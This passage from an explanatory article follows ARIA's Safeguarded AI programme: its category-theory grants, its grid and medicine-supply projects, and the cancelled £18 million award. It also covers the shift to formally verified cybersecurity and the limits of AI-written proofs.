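If ARIA spent the full £3.5 million on its 22 theory projects, the average project received about £160,000. Together, the projects were to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. One researcher would eventually combine the results in a dissertation-length document. Dalrymple's best case was something like the relational model that Edgar Codd published in 1970, which became the basis of most databases.

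Applied category theorists did especially well, with at least nine of the 22 projects using category theory. This branch of mathematics describes things by how they connect to one another, so it suits tasks like joining an epidemic model to a model of the electricity grid. One of the projects, at Topos Research UK, was to help experts and AI design an auditable model of the setting in which an AI system would operate.

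The call had made this likely. Dalrymple said he was open to other approaches, but at least six of the 11 themes he suggested came from category theory. One was string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires and have exact rules for what each drawing means.

Oxford researchers led three of the theory projects. They also led two of the nine applications projects, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Nobuko Yoshida, who works on proving that communicating programs follow their protocols, had a leading role in one theory project and one applications project.

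Some of the researchers ARIA funded had helped develop the idea. Alessandro Abate, who led one of the Oxford theory projects, had co-written the May 2024 paper, which came out between the opening of the theory call and its results. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy to extend infra-Bayesianism, a theory she had helped develop and that Dalrymple originally wanted his world model to use. Her project was one of seven theory projects that ARIA listed as closed by August 2026, while 15 were still active. The closed projects may have just reached the end of their first grants.

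For most of the other recipients, there is no sign of a role before the launch, though some may have attended the December 2023 workshop, where the questions were all mathematical. The field is small, and four researchers each belonged to two of the 22 projects. The recipients' influence is easier to see later. In May 2026 Ammann described category theory as the programme's bet for making different kinds of model work together, and her reading list included papers by Abate and at least three other researchers ARIA had funded.

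### What three of the projects did

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, working with Abate, studied the certificates themselves. The function B in the grid example, whose expected score never rises, is a simple supermartingale certificate. It can show that a blackout is unlikely ever to happen. But many safety rules concern order or repetition, such as a rule that the controller must eventually restore supply every time a line fails. Giacobbe's team wanted to cover such rules with certificates that an AI could learn and a program could check efficiently.

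At Oxford, Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster worked on a real version of the grid problem. Britain is adding millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries to its network, and small changes in when they draw power could free as much energy as several large power stations supply. A central computer would struggle to manage them all. Morstyn and Foerster's project, SAGEflex, uses many AI controllers that learn by trial and error to make local decisions that work well together. Power companies had not adopted this method because nobody could guarantee its safety. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded set of test problems, and software for developing and comparing controllers.

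HASH, a start-up, studied the supply of medicines through a project called SAILS, which its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, and chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, led. According to ARIA, they interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. They then began building and testing systems with industrial partners, hoping to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

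The interviews matter because much of what a world model needs here isn't in any scientific paper and can't be deduced from axioms. To guarantee that a hospital stays stocked, for example, a planner has to account for how long customs checks really take and what warehouse staff do when a refrigerator fails.

### How ARIA dropped the £18 million award

ARIA planned to give nearly a third of the programme's £59 million to a single organisation that did not yet exist. It would do the machine-learning work in the thesis, from drafting world models to training controllers. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) started the search in August 2024. ARIA expected the organisation to keep most of its inventions as trade secrets.

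Under the rules Dalrymple set in June 2025, for-profit companies could not receive the money, and universities could not host the work directly. An AI company could take part only by creating a UK non-profit with its own board and legal structure. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million promised from other sources. Proposals could include up to 10 pages on technical questions and 40 on the organisation, covering issues such as how to stop a later restructuring from separating the technology from its mission.

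For one of the technical questions, applicants had to predict how far they would improve on off-the-shelf AI tools over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. As the 1 October deadline approached, Dalrymple came to think that general progress would account for most of the improvement. He said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would "come online soon by default".

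Dalrymple described the decision as the result of a few conversations. He told Ammann and Ant Rowstron, ARIA's chief technology officer, that he would more likely than not select nobody. Rowstron asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not thought of this, but he quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, who was still chief executive, and Gur said, "Great, let's do it." Dalrymple remembered the decision as close to the deadline, so it probably came around the end of September. ARIA published the story on 28 November 2025.

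This was the freedom Cummings had wanted for the agency, including the informal chat with the boss. It probably saved money, since ARIA might otherwise have spent two years building something that companies were about to sell. But it also meant that anyone who planned to apply had to look for outside backers. ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on their plans.

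Dalrymple's evidence came from METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals. METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and the last four or five frontier models had all done better than he expected. He had founded the programme because tests like these have limits, but they were good enough for deciding where to spend money.

His technical reasoning was sound, but he is less convincing about the organisation, which most of the application was about. Better models from AI companies would not by default come with a non-profit board or a duty to humanity. Dalrymple had wanted secrecy and strong governance in case somebody used the method to do harm, and that danger remained when the models improved.

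ARIA's later explanation partly answers this. The original plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might stay inside secure facilities and that the public would receive only narrower, certified products made with it. In early 2026 ARIA wrote that events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A single secure organisation would do little to contain capabilities that anyone could already buy.

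### A new director and a new purpose

In the same update, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the applications work. The first-phase teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. But it would no longer spend £8.4 million on turning their specifications and test problems into products. This left the programme without a funded route to the certified controller that the thesis had promised would be at work in an industry such as electricity.

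By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Ammann and become a technical adviser. ARIA presented the handover as its fixed terms working as intended, since a programme should outlive its founder. There is no sign of a quarrel. Dalrymple had led the change of direction himself, and the contracts for the theory and tooling projects did not change.

In her new thesis that May, Ammann gave two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million would go to tooling instead. An early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

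This changed more than the list of applications. A gatekeeper limits what a powerful AI can do, whereas a proven firewall protects a computer from an attacker whose AI has no limits. The new aim also avoids the problem in Dalrymple's game theory, where choosing safety made sense only if the rival was likely to choose it too, because a hospital benefits from a secure firewall whatever other hospitals or countries do. In exchange, the programme gave up most of its claim to control AI itself, at least for now.

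Dalrymple had already suggested cybersecurity in November, with a formally verified firewall as his leading idea. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send data they used to send over their own wires. He also thought software would produce results sooner than physical industries.

Kathleen Fisher, who was about to replace Gur as chief executive, may have been another reason for the change. At DARPA she had led HACMS, a programme that used formal methods to protect vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, from hackers. Dalrymple cited HACMS in the November interview, and Ammann cited it in the thesis. Neither said that Fisher had asked for the change, and the case for it was strong without her.

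ARIA opened the cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026. It wanted three to six "blue teams" to build important pieces of software and prove their main security properties, and one independent "red team" to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building software and proving its properties, the red team attacks it for one week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target.

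The theory grants from the programme's first year had mostly paid for mathematicians' time, but computing could now take up around half of a blue team's budget. Each team would have two to four people and £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and could spend up to £200,000 on computing in each of about eight cycles before the end of November 2027.

ARIA eventually backed eight projects with £22 million. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The containment work is the closest to the original gatekeeper, though it would restrict what an agent can reach on a computer rather than limit the harm it does in the world. ARIA also kept the call open to more teams, reviewing applications every quarter.

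These sums add up to more than the £59 million that ARIA still gives as the programme's total. The theory, tooling and first-phase applications calls, the £1 million for planning, the £18 million moved to tooling and the £22 million for cybersecurity come to £66 million, before counting the money for the social scientists. ARIA may have spent less than it offered on the earlier calls, or some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity after all.

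### What AI-written proofs have and haven't made easier

Proving software correct used to be extremely slow. ARIA's call gives the example of seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines, which took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly one line per person per day. The call also cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, in which ordinary language models wrote a program and proved it correct for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, but for only 27% in Lean.

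In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which is what the computer runs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. These results are narrower than the one for seL4, whose developers proved that it did everything in its specification, but no team of human experts could have produced so many proofs.

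This bears out two of Dalrymple's claims. He had said that an untrusted AI could search for proofs as long as a trusted program checked them, and 180 million lines are too many for people to check by reading. He had also said that proof would catch bugs that tests miss. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software unusual inputs to find faults, and Anthropic still found bugs in them that had gone unnoticed for years. His decision to cancel the £18 million award also looks better, since a company's general-purpose model was doing proof search on this scale within about a year.

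However, software is the easiest case for a world model. To prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, a verifier needs little more than an accurate description of the processor. Even that description can be hard to get. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe their processors' instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that become apparent only when two versions of a chip behave differently.

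ARIA's call also leaves out attacks that trick staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers' software or measure a chip's physical side effects. ARIA estimates that the attacks still in scope account for 30% to 40% of the total cost, so by that estimate even perfect proofs about code would not prevent most of the losses.

The gap is wider for an electricity grid. In the invented example, the overall daily risk of a blackout could be as high as 1 in 940. Even if AI became good enough at proof to cut the certified part of that risk to zero, the overall risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, because nearly all of it comes from days the model doesn't cover.

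AI will probably help with world models too, and may already be good at drafting them. But there is no program that can reject every wrong model the way a small program can reject every wrong proof. Somebody has to compare the model with the world, through measurements, experiments or interviews like HASH's. So an AI that writes the model needs much closer supervision than one that only searches for proofs.

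The programme began as an alternative to testing, but its newer plans sensibly bring testing back. The red team exists because, as ARIA concedes in its call, a specification may be incomplete and a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in use. Ammann also wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that raise an alarm when a running system's observations stop matching its model.

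They can't settle the sceptics' original argument with Dalrymple about whether anyone can model a complicated part of the physical world well enough for a proof to mean much. SAGEflex and HASH were working on that question, and ARIA cancelled the phase that would have tested their answers in real use. Ammann has raised the possibility of another applications call in 2027, but the programme is due to finish at the end of that year, so a certified controller on a real grid would probably need another funder.
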